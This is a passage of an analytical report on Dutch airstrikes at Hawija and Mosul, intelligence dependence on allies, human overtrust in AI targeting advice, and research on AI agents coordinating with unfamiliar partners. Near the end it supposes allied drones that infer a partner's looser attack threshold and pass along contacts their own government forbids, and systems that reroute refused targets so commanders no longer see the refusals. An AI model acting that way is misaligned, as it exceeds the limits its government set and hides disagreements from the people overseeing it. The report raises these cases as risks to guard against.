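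An addendum by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) showed that the Dutch had known about the weakness from the start. In October 2014 the head of Dutch military intelligence warned the chief of defence that Dutch officers in the coalition's headquarters could not see the data behind American intelligence. That same month, a Dutch officer in Qatar who was dealing with a different strike wrote that he simply had to trust the collateral damage estimate, because he was not allowed to see the calculation.

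The intelligence service thought a proper solution would take dozens of extra staff, a few million euros and up to a year. The government had already told parliament how many people it would send, and that limit left no room for the extra staff. The service's specialists didn't start work at the Qatar centre until May 2016, almost a year after Hawija.

The pilots could not provide a last check either. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the commission found the pilot had no say, although the minister at the time had told MPs that the pilot could have called off the attack if worried about the risks.

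The Dutch government maintains that the strike was lawful, and an American military investigation concluded that commanders had met their legal obligations. The Sorgdrager Commission left the question of legality to the courts. Even if the government is right, the red card holders had to judge the strike's legality without seeing much of the evidence for it.

### The missing video

After the strike, the Dutch also had trouble finding out what they had done. Their red card holders had no direct access to the American drone footage. The secure connection could not carry video to the Dutch base in Jordan, so the commander there did not see the footage until two weeks later.

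A Dutch F-16 had filmed the area the next morning. In 2022 the defence ministry told the commission that somebody had judged the images irrelevant and recorded over them. In March 2025, two months after the commission published its report, the ministry found the footage at an air base in Leeuwarden. It showed that the industrial zone was gone and nearby homes were in ruins. The commission then reopened its inquiry.

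Investigators disagree about how much the footage mattered. A second inquiry, led by Harm Brouwer, found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden it. According to Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), Brouwer's team thought the footage had little operational value because the American drone took better pictures. The Sorgdrager Commission considers it a crucial source that the Dutch commander in Jordan should have used for his after-action report, which goes to public prosecutors. Both views are defensible. The footage could not have changed the decision to attack, and better images existed within hours. But for several days it was the best view of the damage that the Dutch detachment could examine itself.

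The peace organisation PAX notes that, even after the operation, the Netherlands seems to have had little access to American information, including the uncensored version of the US investigation. A government with so little access cannot judge the evidence before an operation or learn much from the result.

### Mosul: nobody broke the rules

By March 2016 the Dutch had filled some of the gaps. Their red card holder was able to consult a legal adviser and Dutch intelligence staff before accepting a target at the University of Mosul. Nobody found anything missing from the file, but the strike still killed seven civilians.

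The coalition believed that two adjoining buildings formed a single ISIS headquarters with guarded entrances. On 22 March, Dutch F-16s hit one building and another ally hit the other. The Dutch investigators later concluded that a wall had separated the buildings and that the one their jets hit was very probably residential. It had housed university families, and probably ISIS families for short periods. The dead were two men, four women and a three-year-old child, from two families.

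The last intelligence update and the collateral damage estimate both dated from 1 February, seven weeks before the strike. The estimate accounted for three mosques, a stadium and a school nearby, but it assumed that no civilians would be in the building itself, and it could not include people who passed through later.

Much had changed by then, partly because of the coalition's bombing. Relatives told the investigators that airstrikes elsewhere on the campus on 19 March had driven out the last residents. The two families spent nights with relatives, because most strikes came at night, and returned during the day to clear broken glass and pack their belongings. The Dutch bombs fell during the day. The file was seven weeks old, so it could not have included this routine.

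Defensiestaf found no procedural errors and blamed nobody. It judged that the building was a lawful target based on the information available in 2016, but would not be based on what is known now. The seven-week gap was shorter than the coalition's maximum, which remains secret. The investigators thought such a long limit was risky for a building that was a target only because of how ISIS was using it, since that use could change quickly. They could not say whether fresher intelligence would have changed the decision.

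They also defended relying on allies. A coalition could hardly function if every member ran its own targeting process, and no small country can check all the intelligence itself. This is a serious objection to requiring a full national review of every strike, because allies would lose much of the benefit of working together if each had to repeat the whole analysis.

### Two official versions of one strike

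US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, still does not accept the Dutch findings. In 2017 Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, reported possible deaths to CENTCOM. CENTCOM assessed the report as "non-credible" and, as was usual with such assessments, did not tell the Netherlands. The Dutch learned of the allegation from journalists in 2023, then visited the site, interviewed relatives, collected death certificates and sent CENTCOM their main findings. CENTCOM replied in September 2025 that its assessment stood.

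Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm in Modern Conflict* explains that CENTCOM based its "non-credible" assessment on a lack of information, not on a finding that nobody died. The article also cites an internal US review in which aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of the 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. The review shows that footage without visible casualties is weak evidence that nobody was hurt. It does not show that aerial video misses 90% of all casualties, because it counted only cases that somebody had investigated on the ground.

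The first report on the Hawija strike had a similar problem. The form had a field for civilian harm from each weapon, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". The pilots entered "no" for all six bombs, although they had noted damage around the target. Their commander told the Sorgdrager Commission that "no" was the standard entry unless there was hard proof.

These records could cause further harm if militaries used them to train software. A model trained on the Hawija form would treat the bombing of an explosives store in a town as a strike that hurt no civilians. Two allies could also train their models on conflicting records of the Mosul strike, because one records seven civilian deaths and the other records none. The models' collateral damage estimates might then differ even if both governments cared equally about civilians.

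### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

At Hawija and Mosul, the Dutch relied on mistaken evidence that they could not check. A person who reviews an AI system's recommendation may also be unable to check the evidence behind it, and may defer to the system even when their own judgement was right.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed volunteers a quick series of images and asked whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially. The volunteers were not trained officers and had only a moment to look, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a headquarters. But they had given their own answer before they heard the robot's, so requiring officers to record their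 view first may not be enough to prevent overtrust.

Training probably helps. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. Even the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public, so the study is a better guide to what to teach than to how well a trained red card holder would do.

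There is less evidence from real wars, and it is more disputed. In 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. The problem also occurs without machine learning. In 2003, Patriot missile crews trusted wrong classifications from much older automation.

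A coalition headquarters could measure how well its reviewers do by putting an occasional false target into the review queue during exercises and counting how many they reject. Airport security services sometimes test screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images. Reviewers would also benefit from a source that the software had not used, such as a fresh image from another sensor, because someone who sees only the software's evidence has little basis for disagreeing with its conclusion.

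### What the Dutch changed

The Dutch responded to Hawija by strengthening their veto. Previously, a strike went ahead unless the red card holder stopped it, but now a national approval team must consent to every strike. The team must include legal and intelligence experts, and the Netherlands wants to place it where the relevant information comes together and the coalition makes its decisions. The Dutch first used such a team when their F-16s returned to the campaign in 2018.

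Specialists at home can also help the team assess an ally's intelligence, and the team's members will take a course in targeting. The government has promised to tell parliament before a mission about any risks of depending on partners for intelligence. It also wants countries that often fight alongside the Netherlands to sign a letter of intent on what they will settle before an operation, such as how to share reports of civilian casualties.

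The Mosul investigators also recommend that the Netherlands decide at the start of each operation how old intelligence may be for each type of target. They want coalition partners to pass on every report of civilian harm from Dutch strikes, whether or not the partners believe it, and they suggest monitoring local media after an attack.

Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out Further Reforms* (2025) recommends that every country have at least a lawyer and staff who can verify intelligence. The need has grown since the United States cut much of its own work on preventing civilian harm, but the reforms depend partly on US cooperation. The Dutch Ministry of Defence concedes that the team's exact position will depend on what partners allow, and that every country, including the Netherlands, will keep some sources and methods secret. If neither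 may see the collateral damage calculation, an intelligence officer is only slightly better off than a red card holder.

The Dutch could deal with this by deciding in advance what information they need before attacking. If the partner withheld the date of the last observation or the assumptions behind the damage estimate, the team would refuse. The coalition might then give the target to an ally that required less information, so refusing would keep the Netherlands out of a strike it could not justify but would not necessarily protect the people in the building.

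### How much information and time a veto needs

A numerical example illustrates the Mosul recommendation on the age of intelligence. Suppose analysts are 99% sure that only ISIS is using a building, and nobody checks again. Each day there is some chance that this stops being true. The table compares a converted apartment building with a purpose-built barracks. The rates of change are invented, and the calculation assumes that a building never returns to its earlier use.

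| | Apartment building | Barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a change each day | 2% | 0.1% |
| Probability after 7 days | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Probability after 50 days, the gap at Mosul | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Falls below a threshold of 0.95 | Day 3 | Day 42 |
| Falls below a threshold of 0.80 | Day 11 | Day 213 |

A single time limit for every target would be either far too long for the apartment building or needlessly short for the barracks. A strict ally should also set a shorter limit than a permissive one, because certainty about the target will fall below its higher threshold sooner. Neither ally can set its limit if the message gives a score without the date of the last observation.

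Software could make the veto stronger here. It could automatically lower a score as the evidence aged and warn the officer when something happened nearby. If such a program had received reports of the coalition's strikes on the Mosul campus on 19 March, it could have flagged that the daily life recorded before 1 February had probably changed. A person would still have had to look again, but would have known that it was necessary.

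Time is the harder constraint. The Dutch used weapons just over 2,100 times during about 33 months of operations against ISIS, or roughly twice a day, and their reviewers still missed the problems at Hawija and Mosul. On the first day of the Iran war, there were 1,000 strikes. A country that took on a tenth of a campaign at that pace would receive a target every 14 minutes. If a proper review took 40 minutes, the country would need three approval teams on duty at once, or nine to cover the day in eight-hour shifts.

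A country with only one team would fall behind in reviewing strikes. Under the old red card, unexamined strikes could go ahead because nobody had objected in time, while under the new Dutch system they would wait. Waiting is usually safer when the target is a building that has stood there for months. But the coalition would strike fewer targets, and its commanders might press the country to review them faster or hand the approval to someone else.

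No national team has time to study a missile that will land in three minutes, so governments have to decide beforehand which kinds of object their systems may engage, in which areas and on what evidence. They can still refuse permission for a whole category, such as aircraft that might be carrying passengers. Officers can also suspend permission when conditions change, if they find out in time. During the attack, operators would have to rely on the systems to apply each government's limits correctly.

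## The case for agents that adapt to unfamiliar partners

Governments can set limits for their own systems before an attack, but they cannot foresee every allied system that theirs will meet. NATO's 32 members could form 201,376 different groups of five countries, and each country could bring various systems whose software changes with updates. Allies will never rehearse more than a tiny fraction of these combinations. The fourth remedy is therefore to build agents (programs or machines that choose their own actions) that can cooperate with partners they have never met.

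A common standard reduces the number of connections, but it mainly fixes the form of messages. Two missile batteries may exchange messages perfectly and still tend to shoot different drones first. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons not to rely on fixed protocols: nobody can write one in advance for every situation, and nobody can make agents with different owners follow it. The paper is about AI agents in general, but both reasons apply to NATO too.

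### Three assumptions about the team

Researchers use the term "ad hoc teamwork" for the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with teammates it has never met or trained with. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the formal work back to a 1996 study of simple repeated games with one teammate. Later models added several teammates, changing surroundings, and teams whose members come and go, as they do in a coalition.

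Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define the problem by three assumptions:

- There is no prior coordination. The agent and its teammates cannot assign roles, agree on a protocol or train together beforehand, although the agent may bring general knowledge of the task.
- The agent has no control over its teammates. It can influence what they do, but it cannot rewrite their programs or change how they learn.
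- The teammates are willing to collaborate. They share a common objective, and any other goals they have do not conflict with it.

The assumption about control describes allies well, because no government will let another rewrite its targeting software. Ruling out prior coordination is stricter than most coalitions need, since allies train together and exchange documents. The assumption of a common objective is doubtful. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of research goes further and gives every teammate the same reward function, the formula that scores outcomes for a learning agent.

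Researchers usually measure success as an average. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let *J*(π, *t*) be the team's expected score when the agent works with teammate *t*. Then

score of π = average of *J*(π, *t*) over teammates *t* that the agent has not met

An average score can hide an agent's failure with one partner. An agent that scores 100 with nine partners and 0 with a tenth averages 90, so it ranks above an agent that scores 85 with all ten. A coalition might well prefer the second agent, especially if the agent will work alongside the tenth partner at the front.

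Raw scores also mislead when a partner is weak. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for comparing ad hoc teamwork methods, therefore divides the team's score by the best score that any agent could reach with that partner. A team that scores 12 out of a possible 15 gets 0.80, which is better than the 0.75 for a team that scores 18 out of a possible 24. *JaxAHT* also found that the usual way of estimating the best possible score often underestimates it, which makes agents look better at cooperating than they are.

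### Guessing what kind of partner it is

A common method starts from a list of partner types, each a rule that predicts what a partner of that type would do. The agent assigns each type a probability. Whenever the partner acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by how likely that type was to act that way, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It then chooses the action with the best expected outcome.

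According to Mirsky and colleagues, designers have written partner types by hand, learned them from data, and generated them by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. One group based its types on many students' answers to an assignment. Allies could base theirs on recordings of military exercises.

Suppose missile batteries from two allied militaries defend a town with no working radio link between them. Each raid contains a fast drone and a slower one that is nearer. One battery's AI models its partner as following one of three rules: shoot at the nearest drone first, shoot at the fastest first, or hold fire until a camera confirms the target. In the first raid the partner fires at the fast drone, and in the second it holds fire.

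| Partner type | Chance of firing at the fast drone | Chance of holding fire | Probability at the start | After the first raid | After the second raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Fastest first | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Camera first | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

For the first raid, the battery multiplies 0.50 by 0.1, 0.30 by 0.8 and 0.20 by 0.1, which gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.02. These add up to 0.31, so the new probability of "fastest first" is 0.24 / 0.31, or 0.77.

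One partner type is now the most likely, but the battery still cannot safely leave the next fast drone to its partner. Across all three types, the chance that the partner will fire at that drone is 0.16 × 0.1 + 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.1, or about 0.64, which leaves more than one chance in three that it will not. After the second raid, the chance that it will fire drops to 0.49.

The method can choose only among the types on its list. Suppose the partner's real rule is a national caveat that lets it fire only over its own territory. In five of ten raids, the fast drone crosses that territory and the partner shoots at it. In the other five, neither drone does, and the partner holds fire. The battery would then give "fastest first" a probability of about 0.75 and "camera first" about 0.25. Both types are wrong, but the probabilities don't show this. Designers can add a type for "none of these",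 but they would have to guess how such a partner behaves.

### Learning from earlier partners

In PLASTIC-Policy, a method that Mirsky and colleagues describe, an agent has recordings of each team it has worked with and a separate policy it learned with each one. When it joins a new team, it searches each old team's recordings for the moment most like the present one, then compares what happened next in the recording with what happens next in the new team. A close match makes it more likely that the new team behaves like the old one, and the agent can then use the policy it learned with that old team.

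This approach handles large or continuous problems, such as flying, better than planning does, because simulating every possible partner in them takes too much computing. It is less suited to new mixtures of partners, because the recordings describe whole teams. An agent that had worked with a Dutch and Polish team and a Danish and Romanian team would have no policy for a Dutch and Romanian team. An agent that kept a separate type for each country's system could combine the Dutch and Romanian types.

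Agents can also prepare by training with varied partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains partners from different random starting points and saves copies at different stages, so that the agent practises with weak partners as well as skilled ones. *JaxAHT* compared several such methods in three games, using the same amount of computation for each, and none was consistently best. Methods that modelled the partner helped mainly in tasks where players had distinct roles.

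Training with varied partners may not prepare an agent for partners that were built differently. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that are supposed to adapt during play by reading a record of earlier rounds. The agents learned from games with partners produced by reinforcement learning, then played with partners that followed hand-written rules. They often did worse than agents acting at random, and they did not improve as they saw more of a partner, even though its behaviour never changed. These were specialised models trained on records of one cooking game, so the result may not apply to general-purpose language models. Still, it gives militaries reason not to approve an adaptive system on the basis of its performance with training partners that its own engineers built.

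### Choosing what a stranger would choose

An agent that has no chance to observe its partner must pick an action that a stranger would also pick. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

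The nine better levers are identical, so a player who wants one of them has to pick at random. If both players do this, they match one time in nine, and their expected payoff is 1/9, or about 0.11. If both choose the odd lever, they always match and earn 0.9. Sensible strangers therefore choose the odd lever, even though a match on it pays 0.1 less.

Ordinary training leads to the opposite choice. In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself, so they can all settle on the fourth lever and collect the full point every time. An agent trained elsewhere may settle on the seventh. In 30 runs, self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed when paired with one another, while agents trained by Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, earned 0.9 in both cases. Allied drones could face a similar choice if they lost contact and had to regroup on one of ten hills. If nine were equally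 good and otherwise alike, the drones should go to the tenth, even if it were slightly further away.

In other-play, the designers list the features of a game that can be swapped without changing it, such as the order of the levers. The training program relabels these features at random, differently for each copy of the agent. The copies cannot rely on a private convention such as "choose the fourth lever", so they learn strategies that work without one.

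Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. The researchers trained 12 agents by each of four methods, then paired agents that had trained separately, a test known as cross-play.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score in cross-play |
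|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with practice in judging cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods' scores differ by less than 0.2 points when agents play with their training partners, but by almost 20 points when they play with strangers. One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". A government that tested its drones only with one another would see scores like those in the middle column, and would need cross-play with an ally's drones to find out how well they work with unfamiliar partners. Other-play accounts for only part of the improvement, since practice in judging whether a card was playable helped more on its own than other-play did.

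The benefit extended to human partners. Twenty members of a board-game club each played with both kinds of agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Other-play depends on knowing beforehand which parts of a task can be swapped. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that in a cooking game this changes with the layout of the kitchen, and real terrain is rarely so symmetrical. The method also assumes that the partner has prepared for strangers too. Even then, good strategies can clash, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows with a two-stage game played with two levers. Players who happen to choose the same lever in the first stage could both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan works only if both follow it. The paper adds a rule for breaking such ties, but both designers would have to adopt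 it, which brings back some of the prior agreement the method was meant to avoid.

### Language models with half a map each

Unlike agents trained for a single game, language models can talk to a new partner. Davidson and colleagues tested how well 32 models did this. They generated six-by-six mazes with walls on about 30% of the squares and gave each model in a pair a copy with about half the squares hidden, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. The models made one move at a time, had to agree on each move, and had up to 50 turns. The researchers did not tell them how to describe the map or their moves. A third model read each conversation and extracted the agreed route. A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal and 0.5 for getting halfway.

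About half the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with the full map. About a third of the models did significantly worse when working alone with the map split into two halves. When two copies of the same model each held one half, nearly all the models did worse than they had alone. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes by itself, but two copies of it reached the goal in only 1% of attempts.

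The next table gives average scores for some mixed pairs and, for comparison, for each model working with its own copy.

| Models | First model starts | Second model starts | First with its copy | Second with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
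| GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

A strong model usually improved a weak partner's result, but the pair rarely did as well as two copies of the strong model. The order of speaking also mattered. When the strong model o3 spoke first, it defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the squares it could not see. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its vaguer style and stopped trying to assemble the whole map.

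Some failures would be familiar to artillery officers. In one conversation, a model gave positions as row then column, while its partner read them as column then row. The start and goal were in opposite corners, at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so they did not reveal the mistake.

A good opening message helped most. When o3 wrote only the first message and a weaker model then took over, the weaker pair's score rose substantially. Bringing in o3 later to rescue a struggling pair worked less well. Across 53 pairings, those that did more to establish a shared map and shared terms scored higher (correlation 0.69). The correlation alone does not prove cause, since strong models may do both better, but it persisted when the researchers controlled for strength.

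This is partly an argument for standards among allies. If most of the benefit comes from the first message, NATO could specify what that message contains, including the coordinate system, the clock, the units and what the sender can see, and let the systems determine the later messages.

Newer models have replaced these, and even in 2025 two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99 and did only slightly worse in larger mazes. The strongest models of 2026 would probably solve the mazes easily. However, small versions of large models did especially badly, and a drone with little computing power and no reliable link to a data centre may have to run a small model. Both models in the maze also had the same goal, so the task tested whether they could share a map but didn't include any disagreement about where to go.

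### Refusing to act without enough evidence

None of these methods limits the harm an agent may do while it adapts. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) adds such a limit. The method needs recordings of past encounters, a set of candidate policies, a list of possible partner types, and a list of behaviours to avoid, such as collisions. It uses one part of the recordings to estimate which types the partners are and how the surroundings respond to actions. It uses the rest to calculate a cautious bound on how each candidate policy would behave. It then discards every policy that might break a limit and returns the best performer among those left, or "No Solution" if none is left.

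The method also makes a bad policy unlikely to pass by luck, even when the designers test many candidates. It divides the allowance for error among them, so ten candidates sharing a 5% allowance get 0.5% each. In the researchers' tests, the method consistently found policies that stayed within the limits.

The guarantee applies to average harm over many missions, so a single mission can still go badly wrong. It also requires partners to behave as they did in the recordings and not react to the agent. An ally's software update could break that condition. Even so, "No Solution" would be a useful answer for a coalition, because commanders would learn before the mission that they had too little evidence to let two systems work together. They could then keep the systems in separate areas.

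### How far to trust an ally's machine

The closest military research is about people who have to adapt to an ally's AI. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) came from a joint programme on coalition operations supported by the US Army's research laboratory and the British defence ministry. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its abilities deserve. They normally learn how much to rely on it by using it and noticing where it fails. In a coalition, the system may belong to another country and the operation may start within days, which leaves little time to learn.

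Tomsett and colleagues propose that an AI system should explain each result and flag inputs that are unlike its training data. In their example, an analyst uses a coalition classifier to identify enemy vehicles. For one vehicle, the explanation shows that the classifier relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints different kinds of vehicle the same way, and concludes that the answer may be wrong. A second vehicle has a camouflage pattern that was not in the training data. An explanation could mislead here, but the classifier flags the image as unfamiliar, so the analyst knows not to rely on its answer.

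The example is invented, and the paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. It acknowledges that explanations can make people trust a system too much, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to check a model's estimate of its own ignorance. Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding*, built software for studying such questions. It shows sensors on a city map, marks each with the flag of the country that owns it, and highlights which parts of a video led a model to report a shooting. The team had demonstrated the software with recordings from live exercises but had not yet run the planned experiments with human participants.

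Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, also want systems to be "tellable", meaning that a person can give them facts directly. The analyst could tell the classifier that camouflage does not indicate the type of vehicle, instead of training it on hundreds of new images. That would be a great advantage in a short operation, provided the system could check who was giving it the fact.

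Without such help, people rely on reputation. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes "swift trust", the provisional trust in teams that form quickly, which may rest on certificates or group membership. An officer might therefore trust a classifier because it comes from a NATO ally. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* notes that trust can also drop sharply after one visible error. The officer could then go from trusting the classifier too much to trusting it too little, although its accuracy had not changed.

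### From games to combat

Adaptive agents learn from repeated encounters, and a war may offer few of them. An agent would need about 300 encounters without a failure before anyone could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a failure. Two allied batteries might face ten raids together in a month, and a software update to either one could make the earlier raids poor evidence of later performance. Exercises and simulators can supply more encounters, but governments set rules of engagement and caveats for each operation, so an ally's system may behave differently in war.

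Allies also hide what their systems can do. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that joins an unfamiliar team to tidy a house. When it arrives, it announces its abilities, and its teammates reply with details such as how much they can lift and how long their batteries will last. A language model then proposes three tasks, ranks them, and checks each against the replies until it finds one that makes sense. This design is sensible for robots that answer honestly, but an ally may refuse to reveal the range of its interceptors, even to friends. If its missile battery doesn't fire, a partner can't tell from that alone whether the target was out of range, the battery had run out of missiles, or the ally's government had forbidden the shot.

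Enemies can exploit an agent that learns from what it sees. Preece and Cerutti, like Tomsett and colleagues, expect adversaries to try to deceive a coalition's AI. An enemy could send cheap drones along the same valley every night for a week, until one battery learned to rely on its partner to shoot them down. It could then jam the partner and send missiles by the same route. A fixed division of the sky would be less efficient during that first week, but the enemy could not train the battery to abandon that division.

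Exploration is also risky. In the earlier example, the first battery can find out whether its partner will take the fast drone only by holding its own fire, and after one raid the risk that the partner leaves the drone alone would be about 36%. Unlike a game player, the battery can't start again if that happens. The danger may be greater if both batteries adapt, because each may predict that the other will take the drone. Jing and colleagues kept each partner's behaviour fixed to avoid this complication, but two allies that both bought adaptive systems would have to deal with it.

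Adaptation is therefore best suited to decisions where a mistake would do little harm, such as which street to search, which road to take or which drone should relay a radio signal. For the two batteries, agreeing that each fires first in its own sector is safer than having each guess what the other will do. An adaptive system could still help by warning its operators when a partner stops behaving as expected.

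### Predicting a rule and accepting it

Even perfect inference would not settle whether one ally should go along with another's rule. In the earlier example, the permissive ally attacks contacts scored above 0.80 and the strict ally requires 0.95. After enough encounters, the strict ally's drone might infer its partner's threshold exactly. Under the usual objective in ad hoc teamwork, the drone would then do whatever maximises the team's score with that partner. If the score counts threats destroyed, the best policy is to look for contacts scored between 0.80 and 0.95 and pass them to the permissive ally, which will attack them. The drone would be helping with attacks that its own government forbids its forces to make.

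Better inference could even increase the strict government's legal exposure, which depends partly on what it knew. If one of those attacks proved unlawful, the government could not easily claim it didn't know its partner's rule, because its own software had inferred it.

The permissive ally's system could cause a different problem by adapting. Once it had learned that the strict ally refuses contacts below 0.95, it could send those contacts to a third country instead. This would save time, but commanders would no longer see the refusals, which might have been the only sign that the two allies disagreed about whom they could attack.

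An agent may also pick up a partner's bad habits, as o3 did when it copied a weaker model's vague messages. Grok 3 mini was a better partner in the same experiment partly because it challenged wrong moves and did not defer to weaker models. A military system must also be able to hold its position on matters its government has decided.

The strict government could program its drone never to forward a contact for attack if the contact's score is below 0.95. The drone could still adapt its route, timing and messages. But officials would have to choose that prohibition themselves. If the permissive ally objected that it was losing valid targets, the two governments would have to negotiate, because their aims would actually conflict.

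## The case for agreed procedures when agents serve different governments

Supporters of the fifth remedy think some clashes between allied systems come from real differences in aims, which better data or software cannot remove. They therefore want governments to agree beforehand how to handle such clashes, whether by bargaining, by letting an arbiter decide, or by refusing to act together.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from disaster relief. After an earthquake, AI agents for a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company negotiate over airspace, routes and supplies. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. LaCroix argues that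 the useful question about an AI system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. Here the answer would differ for each party.

### Two fair plans and no agreement

Suppose two allies have to defend a port and an airfield against drones. Plan X puts all their interceptors at the port, where most of Ally A's troops are. Plan Y splits the interceptors between the port and Ally B's airfield. Either plan works only if both allies follow it. Each cell of the table gives the benefit to Ally A, then the benefit to Ally B.

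| | Ally B follows X | Ally B follows Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ally A follows X | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ally A follows Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that maximises the total benefit chooses X, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. An agent that protects the worse-off side chooses Y, because that side then gets 2 instead of 1. If Ally A's developers build the first kind of agent and Ally B's build the second, the agents follow different plans and both allies get nothing.

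Each agent would keep its standard if the allies changed places, so neither is selfish. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "normative disagreement" for cases like this, where agents are willing to cooperate but fail because they follow different standards of a fair or right outcome.

A coin toss can settle some conflicts of interest. If one plan gave the allies gains of 3 and 2, and the other gave them 2 and 3, every impartial standard would recommend tossing a fair coin. In the port example, a coin toss gives the allies 3 and 1.5 on average. This is the best option by the mathematician John Nash's standard, which multiplies the two sides' gains, because 3 × 1.5 is 4.5 and either plan alone scores 4. But an agent that maximises the total still prefers X, and one that protects the worse-off side still prefers Y, so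 the three standards recommend three different options.

Some demands are unreasonable. If one plan were worth 15 points to ally A and 10 to ally B, and another were worth 1 to A and 11 to B, no impartial standard would favour the second plan. B could not claim to be acting on principle if it insisted on that plan to gain one point.

Bargaining can improve on both plans if one ally can compensate the other. Under X, Ally A could give Ally B something worth 1.5 points, such as transport flights, leaving each with 2.5. Any transfer worth between 1 and 2 points would make both better off than under Y. This assumes that Ally B gains as much from the flights as Ally A loses by providing them, and that staff have time to arrange them. A government might also refuse to leave its airfield open to attack in return for transport.

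### Agents that learned different standards

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them in four games. Some agents took account of how their partner would learn as they themselves learned. Others used a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating according to a chosen standard and punishing a partner that seemed to cheat. The standards were total benefit and total benefit minus a penalty for inequality.

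| Game | What the players do | Result for agents trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Repeatedly choose to cooperate or cheat | Usually cooperated |
| Coin Game | Collect coins on a grid; taking the other player's colour hurts that player | Usually cooperated |
| Iterated Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Repeatedly play the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2) | Slightly worse with the same standard, much worse with different ones |
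| Asymmetric Bargaining Coin Game | Take coins together, which favours one player, or take some alone | Slightly worse with the same standard, much worse with different ones |

The researchers scored each pair from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best possible result by at least one of the standards. In the last game, two tit-for-tat agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that both penalised inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12, but 0.92 when the agents swapped standards. This is probably because only the player who gains less from the shared coins has grounds to claim more. If that player penalises inequality, it sometimes takes a coin alone to even out the gains, and its partner may treat this as cheating. The researchers did find agents punishing partners that were only following another impartial standard.

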